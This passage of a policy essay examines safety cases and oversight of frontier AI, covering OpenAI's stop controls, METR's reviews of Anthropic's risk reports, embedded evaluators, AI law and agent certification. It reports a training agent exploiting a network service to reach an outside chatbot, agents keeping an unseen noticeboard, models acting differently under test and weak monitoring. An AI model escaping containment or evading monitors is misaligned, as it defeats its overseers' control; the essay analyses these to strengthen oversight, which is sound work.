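The dissent is a sensible response to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because it makes one person responsible for arguing against the safety case. It also makes the vetoes more useful, because leaders who all rely on the training team's briefing are likely to miss the same problems the team missed.

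OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review each time a model moved to a wider group of users. The table separates the measures OpenAI described as working from those it was still introducing or planning.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | In force in November |
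| No internet access during frontier training, and an automatic stop if a model reaches the internet anyway | In force in November |
| A central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | In force in November; OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero |
| The written dissent, the individual vetoes and the pause after an unanswered alert | OpenAI was introducing these in September |
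| A framework that turns the guidelines into fixed rules | OpenAI was writing it in September |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those for nuclear power | A long-term aim |

The 35-second stop time is impressive but covers only the last part of a response. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Nearly all of that time passed after the alarm, while people worked out what had happened and what to do. A faster switch would have saved very little time, but the automatic stop would have saved much more because it doesn't require a human decision.

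A veto over training is also different from a veto over release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting these rules. In November, the advisory group and the board committee still had roles similar to those in the 2025 version. When staff disagree about whether to publish an incident, the advisory group decides.

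### Can an employee safely say no?

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the July incident to warn that security was inadequate. Executives told them that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A formal dissent would at least have required someone to answer in writing.

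In early October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they had worked with outside evaluators within the company's norms. They warn that remaining staff no longer know what they may say, and urge OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

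The letter gives one side of a dispute and doesn't show that OpenAI fired anyone for opposing a training run. But whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a person asked to write the next dissent may wonder how frank to be. A company could reduce that worry by having the board committee, rather than the training team's managers, choose the dissenter and decide on any later dismissal.

McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that a system is under control only if somebody can notice that something has gone badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. A company that claims to have control should be able to provide a named person, a date, a number and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI does well on the number and the stop mechanism, but it is harder for an outsider to learn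 which person approved a particular run.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

Anthropic publishes its safety arguments and invites outsiders to criticise them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

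By August 2026 the argument had grown much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that a severe hidden flaw affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support this one, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. A separate claim is that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong, a warrant that most safety cases leave out.

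The report includes a review by Anthropic's model, Claude. The review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent, because a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve the argument.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

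METR therefore accepted the conclusion mostly because of an inability argument. Such an argument weakens as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about the July models is little evidence about next year's models.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public evidence could therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

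The terms of the review also favoured Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers of published reviews still can't tell how many unfavourable ones a company with a veto has blocked.

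METR had much better access for its next review, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

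Better access didn't mean the public saw more. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, and METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

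An earlier review shows the value of such judgement. Anthropic had argued in February, partly from a staff survey, that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

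In all three of these 2026 reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low, but in two of them it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A certifier with the power to refuse deployment should reject an inadequate case even if it privately thinks the system is safe, because the applicant has to show that the system is acceptably safe. METR had no such power, and a negative review did not legally oblige Anthropic to do anything.

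Reviews also arrive late. METR's November review came 113 days after the date of the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. McKee suggests that companies publish both how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it.

### Giving evaluators a desk

Evaluators and developers have responded by placing reviewers inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

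EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six people from METR company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, when the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Testing the final version can't reveal any of this, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

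Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging Face incident still supports its argument, since nobody could have found the agents' noticeboard by testing a finished product.

However, the company can end an embedded evaluator's contract, and evaluators who spend months beside its staff may come to share their assumptions. Publishing the contract would help, especially the terms on redaction and dismissal.

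### What the law requires

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Who could block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, work to assess and reduce risk | The Commission, by acting against a model already on the market |
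| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Passed, but lawmakers have postponed the main duties to December 2027 and August 2028 | A conformity assessment before sale, which developers often carry out themselves | An independent body in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure | Nobody, under this law |
| US FRONTIER Act | Pending | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | A new federal regulator |
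| US MONITOR Act | Pending | Approval before release of an advanced model | A new federal regulator |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for some harms | A new federal regulator |

None of the laws in force requires a document called a safety case, though EU law comes closest. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents about a general-purpose model, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under the EU AI Act, those measures can include withdrawing the model from the market. The developer doesn't need permission before releasing the model.

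Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who follow it must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation untrue, much like the top claim and list of defeaters in a safety case. But each developer chooses its own criteria, so the Commission may receive good arguments for different levels of safety.

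Martino Lena points out that some important choices don't look like choices. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This was the cautious decision, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report lower capabilities. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment.

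She proposes that the EU keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, and that each developer explain its decision at each one. This would help anyone reviewing a safety case by making unstated warrants explicit, though it wouldn't settle which decisions are acceptable.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems follow the older, prescriptive approach. They cover listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The developer must assess the system against the AI Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a substantial change. For many uses the developer does this alone, but some biometric systems need assessment by an independent body, and AI in regulated products generally goes through the existing procedure for that product. A retailer's refund agents would probably not be on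 the list.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. TensorFeed notes that the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar regulatory frameworks.

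Disclosure is useful because a company can be held to account for breaking a published promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices meet the Californian and European rules. But it covers only released models and some of the risks from internal use, so events like those of July could happen again outside its scope.

No federal legislation on this has passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act is the closest to the regime for nuclear sites because developers would need approval in advance. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the act's only Republican backer so far has supported a discussion draft.

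Congress could improve all three by specifying what a developer must submit. A regulator that can block a model only when its own evaluations show danger bears the burden of proof. The power to refuse an inadequate safety case would shift that burden to the company, which knows far more about the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested in 2024 that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

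The companies are also trying to shape these rules. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. It has backed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that resembled the FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft was stronger in some ways, but not clearly better than no law, because it would have displaced so much state law.

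### Certificates for agents

The retailer didn't train its models, and its refund agents aren't a listed high-risk use, so these laws put the main duties on others. If the retailer wants a certificate, it has to look at voluntary schemes.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would cover how the retailer manages AI, but not whether these two agents pay valid claims. Singapore's framework, the source of the refund-agent example, does cover agents that affect one another, but it is guidance and organisations that follow it get no certificate. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative to make AI agents secure and able to work together. Common standards for identity and messages would make a group of agents easier to monitor, but agents that follow them could still block every refund.

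The closest match is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines an audit with regular technical tests. The company is also involved in insuring agents. This could make it stricter, because someone has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss, or more lenient, because it needs customers.

None of these schemes appears to certify a particular group of agents under a particular deployment rule. If the retailer bought two certified agents and connected them with its own rule about blocked refunds, the certificates would cover only the individual agents. The retailer would still have to test the combination or pay someone to do it.

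### Who should judge the case?

Developers are best placed to review their own systems quickly. They can read every log, question the engineers and stop a run in seconds, and only they can redesign a system while it is still easy to change. An outsider who reviews a finished case can usually only approve or reject it. But the executives who judge the risk are also responsible for the release date, as the two OpenAI employees discovered.

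Accredited third parties could be both expert and independent. Accreditation means that an authority has checked the reviewer, and ISO/IEC 42006 already makes this possible for audits of AI management. An evaluator that works with several developers can also notice when one of them makes an unusual assumption. METR's reviews show how valuable third-party review can be even without accreditation.

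The main weakness of third-party audits is that the developer controls the auditor's access and may also pay for the audit. A developer that can choose its auditor will be tempted to pick the most agreeable one. A regulator could remove that temptation by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself, but this couldn't start until a regulator was in place.

Only a government can demand access and enforce a refusal to allow deployment. Companies can withhold voluntary access when reviewers need it. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Governments can also consider people who aren't party to the contract, such as hospital patients who depend on a patch. But many regulators lack the staff to follow a difficult argument, and models change faster than regulators can hire. Hungary has proposed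 putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would help with access and speed if the EU could find enough qualified people.

Outsiders could check more if they could repeat the tests. In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed tests that outsiders can rerun. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The operator of the three coding agents could publish the prompts, the rules, the resources and the software that runs the game. A customer who doubted the figure of no collapses in 459 trials could then repeat the trials.

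Repeatable tests have limits. Developers can't publish tests that would teach people to build weapons, and a model trained on a published test may pass without being any safer. Rerunning a test also checks the measurement but not whether it supports the safety claim, since two laboratories can get identical results from trials that don't resemble real jobs.

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO separate the work into a builder for writing safety cases, a validator for checking them and a registry for keeping them. If the registry recorded refusals as well as approvals, it could stop an operator from taking a rejected case from one validator to the next until somebody accepted it, which the builder and validator can't do. It could also show which certificates rely on a model version that a supplier has since withdrawn.

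These kinds of review work best together, with the strictest reserved for the most dangerous systems. A developer of a leading model should have to satisfy both an outside validator that can publish its objections and a public authority that can refuse deployment. The operator of the hospital cluster should need at least an independent validator. That would be excessive for the shoe retailer's refund system, but the retailer can still meet McKee's test. It could name the head of complaints as the person who may switch off the agents, even if the finance director objects. It could also set the limit at 2 per cent of valid claims unpaid, and switch the agents off in a drill on the first Monday of each month.
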